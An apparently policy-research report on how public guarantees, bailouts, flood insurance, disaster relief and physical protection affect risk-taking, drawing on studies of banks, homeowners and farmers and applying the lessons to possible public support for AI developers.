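A guarantee can also affect banks that don't have it. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel (2011), in *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies*, used credit ratings to estimate which banks in the richer OECD countries could expect public support. They then measured the market share of each bank's protected competitors. Banks whose protected competitors held more of the market took much more risk. They found no evidence that the protected banks themselves took more risk, except for those that were publicly owned.

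Hakenes and Schnabel, in *Banks without Parachutes*, had already explained why this might happen. A bank that expects a rescue expands and competes harder for deposits, which drives up the interest that every bank must pay. Suppose an unprotected bank used to earn 2 on every 100 it lent and now earns 1. Its future profits are worth about half what they were, so its owners have less to lose from a gamble. This is the reverse of the mechanism in Levy Yeyati and Cordella's model, where a guarantee makes survival more valuable to the bank that has it.

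The exception for publicly owned banks fits the German savings banks, which belonged to local governments. But the effect of guarantees does not seem limited to public banks. Dam and Koetter found that expecting a rescue raised banks' risk-taking at least as much when they excluded all the savings banks, and the American banks that applied for money in 2008 had private shareholders.

When the savings banks lost their protection, the other German banks became riskier on Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler's measure, although theory predicts that a reduction in subsidised competition should have made them safer. The recession may have hidden this predicted effect. Some of the risky borrowers whom the savings banks turned away may also have gone to other banks, in which case part of the risk moved with them.

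### Safety in numbers

A government can let one small bank fail, but would find it very hard to let most banks fail at once. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) explains how this can lead banks to take the same risk at the same time, even if none of them is too big to fail.

In a hypothetical system of ten banks, each can earn a safe 4 a year or follow a risky strategy that earns 12 in a good year and loses 10 in a bad one, with equal odds. The risky strategy earns 1 on average, so a bank that is alone in taking the risk, and would get no help in a bad year, does better to stay safe. If the other nine have all taken the risk, a bad year threatens all of them and the government steps in to cover the losses. The risky strategy then earns 6 on average, so the last bank does better to join, and each bank's best choice is whatever the others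 choose.

In Farhi and Tirole's account, the help is often something like an interest rate cut, which the authorities can't aim at one bank. Farhi and Tirole point out that the benefit of a cut grows with the amount that banks have borrowed, while much of its cost to the economy is fixed, so the central bank has more reason to cut rates when banks are heavily indebted together. Refusing is hard for the central bank for the same reason that Kydland and Prescott's government couldn't refuse to build levees once people had settled in the flood plain.

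Before 2008, many large banks did make similar bets by promising emergency funding to separate companies they had set up to hold long-term assets. According to Farhi and Tirole, these companies had almost no capital and paid for the assets with loans that lasted less than a month on average. If lenders stopped renewing the loans, the sponsoring banks would all need cash at the same time. This matches the theory, but it doesn't prove that the banks were counting on a collective rescue. They could also have been copying one another, or exploiting the same loophole in the capital rules, as Farhi and Tirole say they did.

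Investors seem to have expected a government guarantee for banks. *Too-Systemic-to-Fail* (Kelly, Lustig and Van Nieuwerburgh, 2016) studied the prices of put options, which investors can use as insurance against a crash. An investor can insure each bank's shares separately or buy one option on an index of the whole financial sector. The index option is normally cheaper, because some banks do well while others do badly. In a crisis, bank shares tend to fall together, so the price difference should shrink.

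During the financial crisis, the gap between the cost of insuring financial stocks individually and the cost of insuring the sector as a whole grew about fourfold. For insurance against the deepest falls, the gap rose from 0.8 to 3.8 cents per dollar insured, according to the working paper by Kelly and colleagues. They conclude that investors expected the government to prevent a collapse of the whole sector, though it might let any single bank fail. Their model attributes as much as half of the sector's market value during the crisis to this collective guarantee. That share depends on the model, and options can be mispriced for other reasons when markets are in turmoil. The prices are also evidence only of what investors believed, and don't establish whether bankers took more risk because of the guarantee.

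### What carries over to AI developers

These studies are about promises of money, so they are relevant to bailing out an AI developer after an accident. They are much less relevant to public cyber defence or medical stockpiles, which reduce harm without paying anyone's debts.

Even the prospect of a rescue would affect AI developers less through their creditors, which was the main way guarantees affected banks. A developer has no depositors and doesn't depend on debts that it must renew every few weeks. Shareholders supply much of its money, and they have to worry about their own losses whatever creditors believe. Hett and Schmidt also found no comparable change for non-financial companies in 2008, which suggests that bank rescues didn't make investors careless about companies in general. Investors might become less careful about AI developers if a government rescued one.

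However, the lenders who financed OpenAI's data centres through its partners might still check the risks less carefully if they expected the state to keep OpenAI alive. A rescue that left the owners with part of their stake would make the owners less cautious even if the company had no creditors.

The value of survival probably matters more for developers than for most banks, because developers have so much future profit to lose. A developer, like a bank in a general crisis, can lose that profit through no fault of its own, since one company's disaster could lead a government to shut down the whole industry. A promise to spare developers that had taken proper care would then resemble Levy Yeyati and Cordella's rescue, but officials would have to be able to tell which developers had done so. Duchin and Sosyura's study of banks suggests how hard that would be. If officials judged developers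 by a fixed set of safety tests, a company could improve its scores while taking more risk in areas the tests didn't cover.

The effect on rivals would depend on who got the help. Public defences that protect every hospital favour no particular developer. But guaranteed loans or large government contracts for one company would let it cut prices and buy more computing power, which would reduce its competitors' profits. With less to lose, those competitors might release models sooner, and a government that watched only the company it supported could miss most of the harm.

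Collective moral hazard can arise without depositors or favouritism. Suppose one developer lets its AI agents run hospital systems with weak safeguards, and an attacker takes control of them. The government can order that company to withdraw its agents, and hospitals can switch to a competitor. But if all the major developers have used the same weak safeguards and hospitals everywhere depend on their agents, withdrawing them would itself be a disaster. Officials would be more likely to pay for repairs and let the companies carry on. A developer that expects this has less reason to spend money on stronger safeguards than its competitors have, particularly if it would lose customers in the meantime by being more careful.

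Farhi and Tirole propose that regulators supervise the risks banks share and require each bank to hold a minimum stock of assets it could quickly turn into cash. For AI developers, the equivalent would be a limit on practices that the whole industry had adopted, even if no single company stood out as reckless.

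## What flood insurance, disaster relief and public protection did to risk-taking

Governments have also spent decades protecting people from floods and fires, and some of that help resembles cyber defence or emergency response more closely than a bank guarantee does. Levees keep water out of towns, fire crews limit the damage once a fire has started, and subsidised insurance and relief grants compensate people for their losses. People may respond to any of these by living in more dangerous places or taking fewer precautions where they already live.

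### The federal flood insurance programme

Private insurers find floods hard to cover because one flood can damage thousands of houses in a night. *Fifty Years of U.S. Natural Disaster Insurance Policy* (Marcoux and Wagner, 2023) explains that disasters are rare, extreme and geographically concentrated, which complicates both the supply of insurance and the demand for it. In 1968 Congress created the National Flood Insurance Program to offer affordable cover. Residents can buy it only if their town or county regulates building in flood-prone areas, so the law combined a subsidy with a condition on behaviour from the start.

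More than 22,000 communities now take part in the National Flood Insurance Program. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs it, and private insurers service most of the policies. The programme provides over $1.3 trillion of cover and collects about $4.6 billion a year from policyholders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program*.

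For most of its history the programme borrowed small amounts from the Treasury after bad years and repaid them with interest. Hurricane Katrina in 2005 led to far more in claims than its premiums could cover. Since then it has repaid only $2.82 billion of principal, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and in 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the debt. The programme borrowed another $2 billion in February 2025, bringing its debt to $22.525 billion, or nearly five years of revenue. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* put its remaining borrowing power at $7.9 billion. Formally, only present and future policyholders owe this debt, but taxpayers have already absorbed the $16 billion that Congress cancelled and may well absorb more.

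The programme also lacks stable legal authorisation. By May 2026 Congress had passed 35 short extensions since 2017, the latest running to 30 September 2026, according to Leader's Edge's *P&C Government Affairs Update* (2026). Congress let the programme lapse from 1 October to 12 November 2025. During a lapse the programme can't issue new policies and its borrowing limit falls to $1 billion, but it keeps paying claims as premiums come in, as the Congressional Research Service's *What Happens If the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) Lapses?* explains.

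According to older official estimates, houses that flood repeatedly make up about 1 percent of the programme's insured properties but at least a quarter of its claims. Suppose a house floods once every ten years, with $50,000 of damage each time. Covering it costs an average of $5,000 a year. If the owner pays a premium of $2,000 a year, the government in effect gives them $3,000 a year for as long as they stay. A 2021 change tied premiums more closely to each property's risk, which should shrink these subsidies over time.

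WLRN's *Federal flood insurance carries two moral hazards* (2026), by a disaster recovery researcher, objects that critics focus on wealthy owners of coastal property. Poorer households often have too little insurance and can't afford to protect their homes or leave, so some of the people who stay in flood-prone areas aren't taking advantage of a subsidy. Charging them more would not necessarily move them anywhere safer.

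### Did cheap insurance keep people in dangerous places?

Between 1970 and 2010, the population of coastal counties grew by 45 percent, while that of the whole country grew by about 52 percent. The R Street Institute (2020), a free-market think tank, cited the coastal figure and attributed part of the growth to federal flood insurance. The figure is no evidence that insurance drew people to the coast, because coastal counties grew more slowly than the country as a whole.

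*Does the National Flood Insurance Program Drive Migration to Higher Risk Areas?* (Peralta and Scott, 2023) draws a better comparison from the government's slow progress in mapping flood risk. By 1978 the programme had issued rough flood maps to 13,600 of the riskiest communities, whose residents could then buy only limited cover. Full cover required a detailed map, and FEMA took decades to finish these. Government auditors complained in 1983 that FEMA had set no priorities, so some fairly safe, undeveloped places got their maps before more dangerous ones. Once its map arrived, a community had a year to join the full programme or lose access to federal disaster aid, and nearly all joined. The date a community got its map therefore had little to do with whether it was already growing.

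Using tax records from 1990 to 2011, Peralta and Scott estimated that entry into the programme raised a community's population by 4 to 5 percent. Most of the effect came from residents who would otherwise have moved away. The evidence that insurance attracted newcomers was weaker. Each additional flood a county had per year added about 3.6 percentage points to the effect, and the programme made no clear difference where there was no flood risk. Peralta and Scott calculated that the programme put 6.6 percent more people in the path of Hurricane Katrina in New Orleans and 14 percent more in the path of Hurricane Harvey in Houston.

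These estimates are limited by the tax records, which count people by county. A county can contain both a flood plain and a hill, so some of the people who stayed may have lived on safe ground. The estimates may also reflect other effects of joining the programme, which secured a community's access to disaster aid and subjected it to building rules. Peralta and Scott think the aid mattered less than the insurance, because aid was capped at $33,000 per household while insurance covered up to $250,000. They can't tell how much of the effect came from the subsidy. Even at full price, insurance would make a flood plain more attractive to people who dislike risk, but those people would then be paying for the risk they added.

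In Florida, by contrast, Browne and three colleagues had found that housing development shifted from coastal counties to inland ones after communities joined the programme. Peralta and Scott report that Browne's team suspected the programme's building rules had made coastal construction too expensive. If so, the rules attached to the subsidy discouraged coastal building in Florida more than the subsidy encouraged it.

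### Did insured households take fewer precautions?

Householders can also take more risk by neglecting precautions, such as moving electrical equipment above the likely flood level. *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets* (Hudson, Botzen and colleagues, 2017) applied four statistical methods to surveys from Germany and the United States and found no moral hazard of this kind.

The Wharton Risk Center's *Characteristics and Protective Behaviors of Hazard Insurance Purchasers* (2017) describes the data behind this study and a companion to it. Interviewers spoke to about 2,000 German households along the Elbe and the Danube after floods between 2002 and 2006. In the United States, they telephoned 1,698 coastal residents as three hurricanes approached, starting up to 72 hours before landfall, and interviewed more than 1,000 New York homeowners about six months after Hurricane Sandy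 flooded the city in 2012. Among the New York homeowners, 42 percent of those with flood insurance had taken long-term measures such as raising their electrical equipment, compared with 30 percent of those without. The two groups hardly differed in emergency preparations such as carrying belongings upstairs.

The New York figures don't show that insurance makes people careful, because cautious people tend both to buy insurance and to protect their homes. Suppose that 60 percent of cautious people and 20 percent of careless people would raise their electrical equipment without insurance, and that insurance lowers these shares to 50 and 10 percent. If four fifths of insured people are cautious but only a quarter of uninsured people are, then 42 percent of the insured and 30 percent of the uninsured will have raised their equipment. These match the New York figures, even though insurance in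 this example makes both cautious and careless people less likely to raise their equipment.

About two thirds of the insured New Yorkers had bought their policies because the law required it, so their having insurance isn't a sign that they were cautious. But the requirement applies in the most dangerous zones, where everyone has more reason to protect a house.

Following the same households over time is a better test. *Investigating moral hazard and property-level flood resilience measures through panel data* (Hudson and Berghäuser, 2023) uses interviews with German households 9, 18 and 45 months after a flood in 2013. Between interviews, currently insured households added about 1.6 more cheap protective measures, such as moving chemicals out of the cellar, and 0.9 more expensive ones than uninsured households did. Households that already had insurance at the previous interview added fewer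 expensive measures than the newly insured. They may have grown careless, or they may have had less left to do.

Only 227 of the original 1,652 households answered all three times, and the questions covered new precautions but not abandoned ones. Hudson and Berghäuser also found that people who trusted the federal government more on floods added slightly fewer expensive measures. This finding is closer to the worry about AI developers than the one on private insurance, because it concerns trust in public protection.

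There are reasons to expect more moral hazard elsewhere. Among the Americans with homeowners' insurance in the Wharton surveys, 62 percent didn't know the size of their deductible, so it could hardly have influenced how they behaved. An AI developer with lawyers and a finance department would know what its policy covered. Hudson and Berghäuser also describe economic experiments in which moral hazard appeared when deductibles were low or damage was fairly likely, but not when deductibles were high.

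Even cheap insurance doesn't attract everyone who would gain from it. According to *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance*, fewer than 60 percent of homeowners in high-risk flood zones buy flood insurance, although premiums are only two thirds of the cost of covering them. Some of those without insurance may underestimate the danger, and some may be counting on disaster relief.

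### Relief after a disaster

Disaster relief is free to the recipient, so it may discourage people from buying insurance, an effect called charity hazard. The effect is hard to detect because frequently flooded places tend to receive more aid and also buy more insurance. Aid and insurance can therefore rise together even if charity hazard exists, and early American research found that more aid went with more insurance.

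Kousky, Michel-Kerjan and Raschky (2018), in *Does federal disaster assistance crowd out flood insurance?*, tried to test whether federal aid itself causes people to buy less flood insurance, using policies across the United States from 2000 to 2011. An earlier version limited to Florida, *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Crowd Out Private Demand for Insurance?* (2013), did this by using the fact that federal aid is more generous in election years and in closely contested places, neither of which should otherwise affect how much flood insurance people buy.

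In the national study, federal grants to households averaged $2,984 and reduced the average cover bought the following year by $4,000 to $5,000. That is more than the grant but only about 3 percent of a typical policy. Low-interest government loans had no consistent effect, perhaps because borrowers have to pay them back. Grants did not reduce the number of insured households, probably because the law requires recipients to buy a policy.

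That requirement seems to matter a good deal. *Disasters as learning experiences or disasters as policy opportunities* estimates that a hurricane raises flood insurance purchases by 7.2 percent the following year, but voluntary purchases by only 1.5 percent. The requirement may also explain why *Role of Post-Disaster Federal Payouts on Flood Insurance in the US* found 5.2 percent more policies in counties the year after they received federal payouts. A condition attached to relief can hide or even reverse charity hazard, at least for the behaviour the condition covers.

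The size of the grants also mattered. Insurance cover fell by nearly $18,700 in the parts of Florida with the largest average grants and rose by more than $20,500 in those with the smallest. Kousky and colleagues suggest that people who received little learned that they couldn't rely on the government. People may therefore prepare more for the next disaster if they get little help after the last one.

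Davlasheridze and Miao (2019) studied federal money for clearing debris and repairing public infrastructure, none of which goes to households. When these grants increased, fewer households in a county bought flood insurance. Among the studies of relief, this is the closest parallel to an AI developer taking less care because the state will repair a hospital's network. But homeowners may have taken the public repairs as a sign that they would get help too.

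Buying less insurance doesn't necessarily mean taking less care, because an owner who drops a policy and expects only a small grant has more to lose in a flood and so more reason to protect the house. But some of the loss may fall on a lender. Hoch (2026) points out that homeowners have a kind of implicit insurance because they can stop paying the mortgage on a ruined house, which by itself reduces their demand for real insurance. A judgment-proof AI developer, which can't pay for all the harm it might cause, is in a similar position.

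### Certain relief and uncertain relief

Since 1966, Austria has had a permanent disaster fund financed by taxes. Victims have no legal right to its money, but they can reasonably expect some. In Germany, the government decides on aid after each disaster. When the Elbe and the Danube flooded in 2002, Chancellor Gerhard Schröder promised €400 million in emergency aid while running for re-election, which he won.

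Raschky, Schwarze and colleagues (2010) compared how predictable and unpredictable government relief affect the demand for insurance in *Uncertainty of Governmental Relief and the Crowding out of Insurance*. If one government always pays a quarter of a household's loss and another pays the whole loss one time in four, the average payment is the same. But under the second system the household has a three-in-four chance of bearing the whole loss itself, so anyone who dislikes risk has more reason to insure.

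To test this, they used telephone surveys in Tyrol in Austria and Upper Bavaria in Germany, which both flooded in 2005. Interviewers asked people how much they would pay for full insurance against natural hazards, and whether they considered flood relief a task for the government. People who considered it a government task said they would pay less for insurance, and the difference was larger in Austria, as the theory predicts.

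The evidence is thin, because only 223 people gave usable answers, and they said what they would pay without having to pay it. The German households had all suffered damage, while most of the Austrian ones had not. In a later experiment, students in Mannheim and residents of flood-prone parts of Dornbirn, Austria, made insurance decisions with real money at stake. It found no difference between guaranteed partial relief and uncertain full relief.

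Only 10 to 25 percent of Austrian households have flood insurance, according to CCCA (2025), an Austrian climate research network. It attributes this to expensive premiums and underestimated risk, as well as the expectation of government help. The fund usually pays 20 to 50 percent of the damage, though it has sometimes paid all of it.

### Farmers who expected to be rescued

American farmers can buy heavily subsidised crop insurance, but Congress also gave them emergency payments every year from 1990 to 2010, averaging $1.8 billion a year. Deryugina and Kirwan (2016) used this record in *Does The Samaritan's Dilemma Matter?* to estimate how farmers respond when they expect more help.

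Bad weather can increase both insurance and disaster payments, so Deryugina and Kirwan needed something that affected disaster payments but had nothing to do with farming. They used the share of a county's voters who had supported a third-party candidate in the last presidential election. These voters are loosely attached to the main parties, and politicians may try to win them over by being generous to local farmers, since most Americans like to see farmers supported in bad years. A fairly large rise in this share (one standard deviation) increased disaster payments to the county by about a third.

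When expected payments rose by 10 percent, farmers spent 2 percent less of their own money on insurance. They insured as many acres as before but chose lower coverage. They also spent less on labour and fertiliser, and their harvests and revenue fell. These farmers were running businesses, and their response is some of the best evidence that the hope of a rescue can reduce effort as well as insurance.

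However, a farmer may spend less on fertiliser without taking more risk, because fertiliser raises the harvest in a good year but doesn't necessarily protect it in a bad one. The lower spending therefore isn't quite evidence of carelessness. The method is also valid only if third-party voting affects farmers' insurance solely through disaster payments. That is more plausible where farmers are a small share of voters, and the results changed little when Deryugina and Kirwan looked only at counties where agriculture provided no more than 5 percent of jobs.

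Governments can also respond to expected help. According to Deryugina and Kirwan, Raschky and Schwindt found that countries receiving more foreign aid suffered more deaths from storms. They found no such effect for earthquakes or floods, and they couldn't observe the countries' preparations directly.

### Levees and fire crews

Physical protection raises a different problem, because it reduces the harm itself. In *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), the American geographer Gilbert White argued that dams and levees alone could not solve the flood problem, because people's decisions about where to build caused much of the loss. Levees can produce what geographers now call the "levee effect", in which the land behind a levee looks safe, more people build there, and a flood large enough to overwhelm the levee does more damage than it would have done before.

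Suppose 100 houses stand on a flood plain. Each year there is a 10 percent chance of a moderate flood that does $50,000 of damage to every house, and a 1 percent chance of an extreme flood that does $200,000. The expected loss is $700,000 a year. A levee that stops moderate floods but not extreme ones reduces it to $200,000. If people then build another 250 houses, the expected loss returns to $700,000, and an extreme flood would now do $70 million of damage instead of $20 million.

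The levee may still have been worth building, because 350 households now live on land they like, and each is much safer than the original residents were. But the town's expected losses have not fallen, and it now has rare, severe floods instead of frequent small ones. Similarly, the lab in Trammell's model responded to outsiders' safety work by deploying a more capable system.

It is hard to measure how often this happens because governments tend to build levees where many people already live or where they expect a town to grow. Towns with levees would probably have grown faster than other towns even without them.

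Spending on firefighting gives a clearer measure of what public protection is worth to the people who receive it. *The Economic Incidence of Wildfire Suppression in the United States* (2023), by the economists Patrick Baylis and Judson Boomhower, uses government records to compare the cost of fighting wildfires that started at different distances from homes in the American West. Agencies spent far more when homes were close. Taxpayers cover these costs and homeowners are not billed, so the spending amounts to a hidden subsidy for living near flammable land.

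The subsidy per home is largest in sparsely populated places, because even a few houses bring in crews and aircraft, and protecting more houses adds little to the cost. If defending a valley costs $1 million, the cost per house is $100,000 with ten houses and $2,000 with 500. Baylis and Boomhower estimate that in the riskiest areas, the expected cost of future protection can exceed 10% of a home's value.

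Their figures measure how much support homeowners receive, not how many houses people built because of it. Many buyers probably never think about who pays for firefighting. But a county that had to pay the full cost of defending remote houses would have a strong reason not to permit more of them. Public crews also defend houses whose owners haven't cleared dry brush, so this protection may discourage care as well as encourage building.

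The same pattern could appear in AI if a public response team had to learn how a new kind of system works after each unusual release. An experimental agent might have few users but still require specialists, equipment and constant readiness. If the state paid for all this, the subsidy per user would be largest for the most unusual and least tested systems.

### What happened when the government withdrew support

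In 1982 Congress passed the Coastal Barrier Resources Act, which ended most federal support for development on designated, largely undeveloped stretches of barrier islands and similar coast. New buildings there could not get federal flood insurance, and the federal government would no longer help pay for roads and bridges or provide most kinds of disaster aid. Owners could still build at their own expense and risk, and state and local governments could still help them.

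Hannah Druckenmiller and colleagues examined the effects of withdrawing federal support from designated areas in *Removing Development Incentives in Risky Areas Promotes Climate Adaptation* (2024). Lawmakers had chosen land that was still empty, so a comparison with ordinary coast would have exaggerated the effect. The researchers instead used machine learning to find areas that had looked like good candidates for designation but had kept their federal support. Development was roughly four fifths lower in the designated areas than in these comparison areas. Flood damage was also lower, saving the federal insurance programme around $100 million a year.

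Some of the building moved to neighboring land, where development increased. The result also depends on how well the researchers identified comparable land, since remote islands and marshes might have stayed empty anyway for reasons missing from the data. And because Congress withdrew insurance, infrastructure money and disaster aid together, nobody can tell which mattered most. Losing infrastructure money could have deterred building by itself, since a house without a road or bridge is hard to sell even if it is well insured.

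Even so, this is the strongest evidence that public support affects how many people put themselves in danger. The withdrawal was also fairly easy to maintain, because there were few residents to abandon. A similar AI policy would withhold support from a particular risky use before anyone depended on that use. For example, a government could announce that it would not pay for public infrastructure or standby teams to support AI agents with unsupervised control of a power grid. Refusing support would be harder once millions of homes relied on those agents, just as it is harder to refuse a levee to a town that already exists.

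### Where to build and how carefully to live there

Lawyers and economists distinguish between how much of a risky activity someone does (the activity level) and how carefully they do it (the care level). In Trout's example of driving, the activity level is the number of miles driven and the care level is the caution taken on each mile. With floods, choosing to live on a flood plain is part of the activity level, and raising the electrical equipment is part of the care level.

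Overall, public help seems to have affected where people live more than how carefully they look after their homes, but the evidence on location is also better. The best studies of location used chance differences in how maps were drawn or a change in the law. Most studies of care compared people who had chosen insurance with people who hadn't, and could easily have missed a moderate effect. The study of farmers, which had a stronger design, did find less effort.

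For an AI developer, the activity level includes which systems it builds, how capable they are and what it lets them control. The care level includes how long it tests each system and how closely it monitors the system after release. If developers responded to public protection as householders did, they might test each model as thoroughly as before but release more powerful models or give them more autonomy. A regulator who checked only the quality of the tests would see no change, even though the possible accidents had become larger.

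Developers may cut back on care more than householders do, because skipping a month of testing mostly endangers other people, while a family that neglects its flood defences endangers its own home and health. Like the farmers, developers also study their incentives more closely than most families do.

Floods also differ from AI accidents in that a householder's carelessness can increase the damage but not the chance of a flood. A developer's precautions affect whether an accident happens at all, and one careless release can harm thousands of organisations. A small drop in a developer's care could therefore do much more damage than the same drop in a householder's.

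In some respects, a developer's customers resemble the householders more closely than the developer does. A hospital that lets an AI agent run its pharmacy chooses to take on a new danger, and it would receive the public help if the agent failed. Peralta and Scott's findings suggest that reliable help could make such hospitals more willing to use risky agents, or slower to stop using them. Developers would then sell more agents for dangerous uses, even if no developer had become less careful. A government could make some of its help conditional on the hospital's own precautions, as the flood insurance programme does with towns.

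## Whether a government can refuse to rescue

The simplest remedy for moral hazard is for the government to promise not to rescue anyone. In the passive version of the Samaritan's dilemma, that promise would be enough if people believed it, but they usually have good reason not to. After 2008, bank regulators tried to address this by making the failure of a large bank less damaging, so that a rescue would be easier to refuse.

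### What regulators changed after 2008

An ordinary company that can't pay its debts goes to a bankruptcy court, which stops creditors from seizing its assets while it reorganises. This can take years. A large bank can't wait that long, because its customers need their accounts to pay wages and rent, and other banks need the money it owes them. In 2008 officials therefore had to choose between letting banks collapse chaotically and rescuing them with public money, and after Lehman Brothers failed they mostly chose to rescue them.

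Regulators began by making banks hold more capital, which is the owners' money and absorbs losses first. International rules raised the minimum common equity from 2 to 4.5 percent of a bank's risk-weighted assets and added a buffer of 2.5 percent. The largest international banks, which regulators call globally systemically important banks, must hold still more.

These banks must also issue long-term bonds that the authorities can cancel or convert into shares if the bank fails, which makes a bail-in possible. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 82 of deposits, 10 of these bonds and 8 of its owners' money, and it loses 12. The owners lose their 8. The bondholders become the new owners of a bank with assets of 88 and deposits of 82, so their shares are worth 6 and they lose 4. The depositors and the taxpayer lose nothing.

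In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banks to write "living wills", which are plans for going through bankruptcy without public money. If a bankruptcy would still endanger the financial system, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) can take over the bank's parent company, dismiss its managers and impose the losses on its shareholders and bondholders, while the bank's branches stay open.

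Dodd-Frank also limited emergency lending by the Federal Reserve. In 2008 the Fed had used section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act to help Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG. The Fed can no longer use that section to lend to insolvent borrowers or to save a single company, and it needs the Treasury secretary's approval. It can still lend to many companies at once, so the limit does little to reduce collective moral hazard. Congress can also vote for a rescue, as it did in 2008 when it approved $700 billion about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it.

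### Whether creditors believed the new rules

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) found that market prices implied a much lower chance of a government bailout for the largest American banks after the 2008 crisis than before it. For the same risk of insolvency, these banks paid roughly 170 percent more to borrow from large investors after the crisis. The rescues of 2008 could easily have led creditors to expect more of them instead, a concern that the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) describes.

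To see how doubts about a rescue could raise a bank's costs that much, suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of becoming insolvent within a year, and its creditors would then lose 60 percent of their money without a rescue. If they think the government is 75 percent likely to rescue them, they expect to lose 0.3 percent a year. If they think a rescue is only 33 percent likely, they expect to lose 0.8 percent, or about 170 percent more. They would therefore charge the bank more to borrow, even though it is no more likely to become insolvent.

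Such estimates depend on separating creditors' fear of insolvency from their doubts about a rescue, and investors may have become warier of banks for other reasons. But Acharya and Anginer reached a similar conclusion with a different method. Before Dodd-Frank, the interest a company paid depended less on its risk if it was a large financial firm than if it was a small one or a large company in another industry. After 2012, large and small financial firms no longer differed in this way.

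The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules among the major economies, also concluded in a 2021 evaluation that the reforms had made large banks sturdier and easier to wind down, but that obstacles remained and governments had kept supporting some failing banks. EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, a note based on an early version of the research by Berndt and colleagues, left open whether governments would have the resolve to use a bail-in when a systemically important bank was about to fail.

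### The bank failures of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. Federal insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor, but nearly 90 percent of the bank's deposits were above that limit, according to the Open Markets Institute.

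Two days later the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC announced that they would fully protect every depositor at the bank and at Signature Bank, which had also just failed. They relied on a legal exception for failures that threaten the whole financial system. The protection did not cover shareholders, and the senior managers lost their jobs.

The Open Markets Institute argues that no such threat existed. The four banks that failed that spring held only 2.5 percent of the market, and few other banks relied so heavily on a small group of wealthy depositors. The institute attributes the rescue to the influence of those depositors, some of whom had helped start the run by warning one another about the bank. This argument may be overstated, because officials had one weekend to decide and couldn't know which bank would be next. First Republic failed seven weeks later, despite the guarantee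 at the other two banks.

Silicon Valley Bank was too small for the strictest post-crisis rules, so it didn't have to issue the bail-in bonds required of the largest banks. Officials had prepared to refuse a rescue to banks that looked too big to fail, but they intervened when a bank that hardly anyone had considered too big to fail collapsed.

The FDIC estimated that protecting the uninsured depositors cost $16.3 billion, and it imposed a special charge on other banks to recover the money. Each bank's share depended on its uninsured deposits, with the first $5 billion exempt, so just over a hundred large banks paid. This spared taxpayers, but it probably did little to prevent the next failure. The failed banks paid nothing, and two surviving banks with equal uninsured deposits paid the same even if one had invested much more recklessly.

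Credit Suisse was a global systemically important bank, and it had the bail-in bonds and the plan for winding it up that the rules required. When customers withdrew their money in March 2023, the Swiss authorities didn't use the plan. They arranged for UBS, a rival, to buy the bank for 3 billion Swiss francs, and the state promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses on certain assets. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that winding up Credit Suisse could have set off an international financial crisis.

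The Swiss regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of bonds that Credit Suisse had issued to absorb losses in a crisis. The bondholders were furious because Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares, even though shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had no legal basis for cancelling the bonds, and the regulator appealed.

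| Group | Silicon Valley Bank | Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Lost everything | Received about 3 billion francs in UBS shares |
| Bondholders | Took losses | Lost 16 billion francs on one class of bonds and nothing on the rest |
| Depositors | Lost nothing, even above the insurance limit | Lost nothing |
| Taxpayers | Paid nothing directly, because other banks covered the cost | Guaranteed some of UBS's losses but never had to pay |

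Governments were willing to let owners and some lenders lose a great deal of money, but they were not willing to let depositors lose any, even those who had accepted the risk by depositing more than the insurance covered. This is compatible with the findings of Berndt and colleagues, who studied what large investors expected rather than what depositors did. But the next time a bank is in trouble, large depositors will have less reason to ask whether it is safe.

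### Promises about AI companies

The US government has so far relied mostly on promises not to rescue AI companies. Newsio's *Trump AI czar Sacks says no federal bailout for AI* (2025) reported that David Sacks wrote on 6 November 2025 that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", the day after OpenAI's chief financial officer spoke of a federal backstop. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025) reported that unnamed officials said a backstop was not being considered.

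Sacks's post was not binding. Later that month, he ended a warning about a recession with the words "We can't afford to go backwards." By June 2026 he had left the job. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, reported that he was by then warning against government stakes in AI companies, while President Trump was hinting that he liked the idea.

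Democrats have since made promises of their own. On 28 October 2026, Representatives Greg Casar and Maxine Waters unveiled a resolution against bailing out the AI industry. *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies* (Luckey, 2026) describes the resolution as nonbinding. The draft text (Casar, 2026) would put the House on record against emergency loans under section 13(3), debt guarantees and capital injections for insolvent AI companies, and for insolvent financial firms that had lent to or invested in them.

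Including the lenders is sensible, because otherwise the next developer could still borrow cheaply. But Casar's draft also explains why the promise would be hard to keep. It puts the combined value of the largest AI-related companies (ten or fewer) at more than $27 trillion, over 80 percent of annual US output, and warns that a crash could be as serious as the one in 2008.

Senator Adam Schiff made a similar pledge in a November Wall Street Journal article, reprinted in *No AI company is too big to fail* (Schiff, 2026). Most of the article is about debt, but Schiff also mentions the "added danger" that courts will hold AI companies liable for damage their agents do, and he wants investors to understand that nobody else will bear that risk. Schiff thus connects his pledge to accidents, which Sacks didn't do.

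Schiff's history of 2008 is a reason to doubt the pledge. He recalls that officials first assured Congress that the trouble in the mortgage market was contained and later begged it for a bailout. Members of both parties reluctantly approved one, though they hadn't planned to rescue the banks either. Schiff adds that regulators should reduce the risk and debt now, before a crisis. That would make a rescue easier to refuse, which a pledge can't do.

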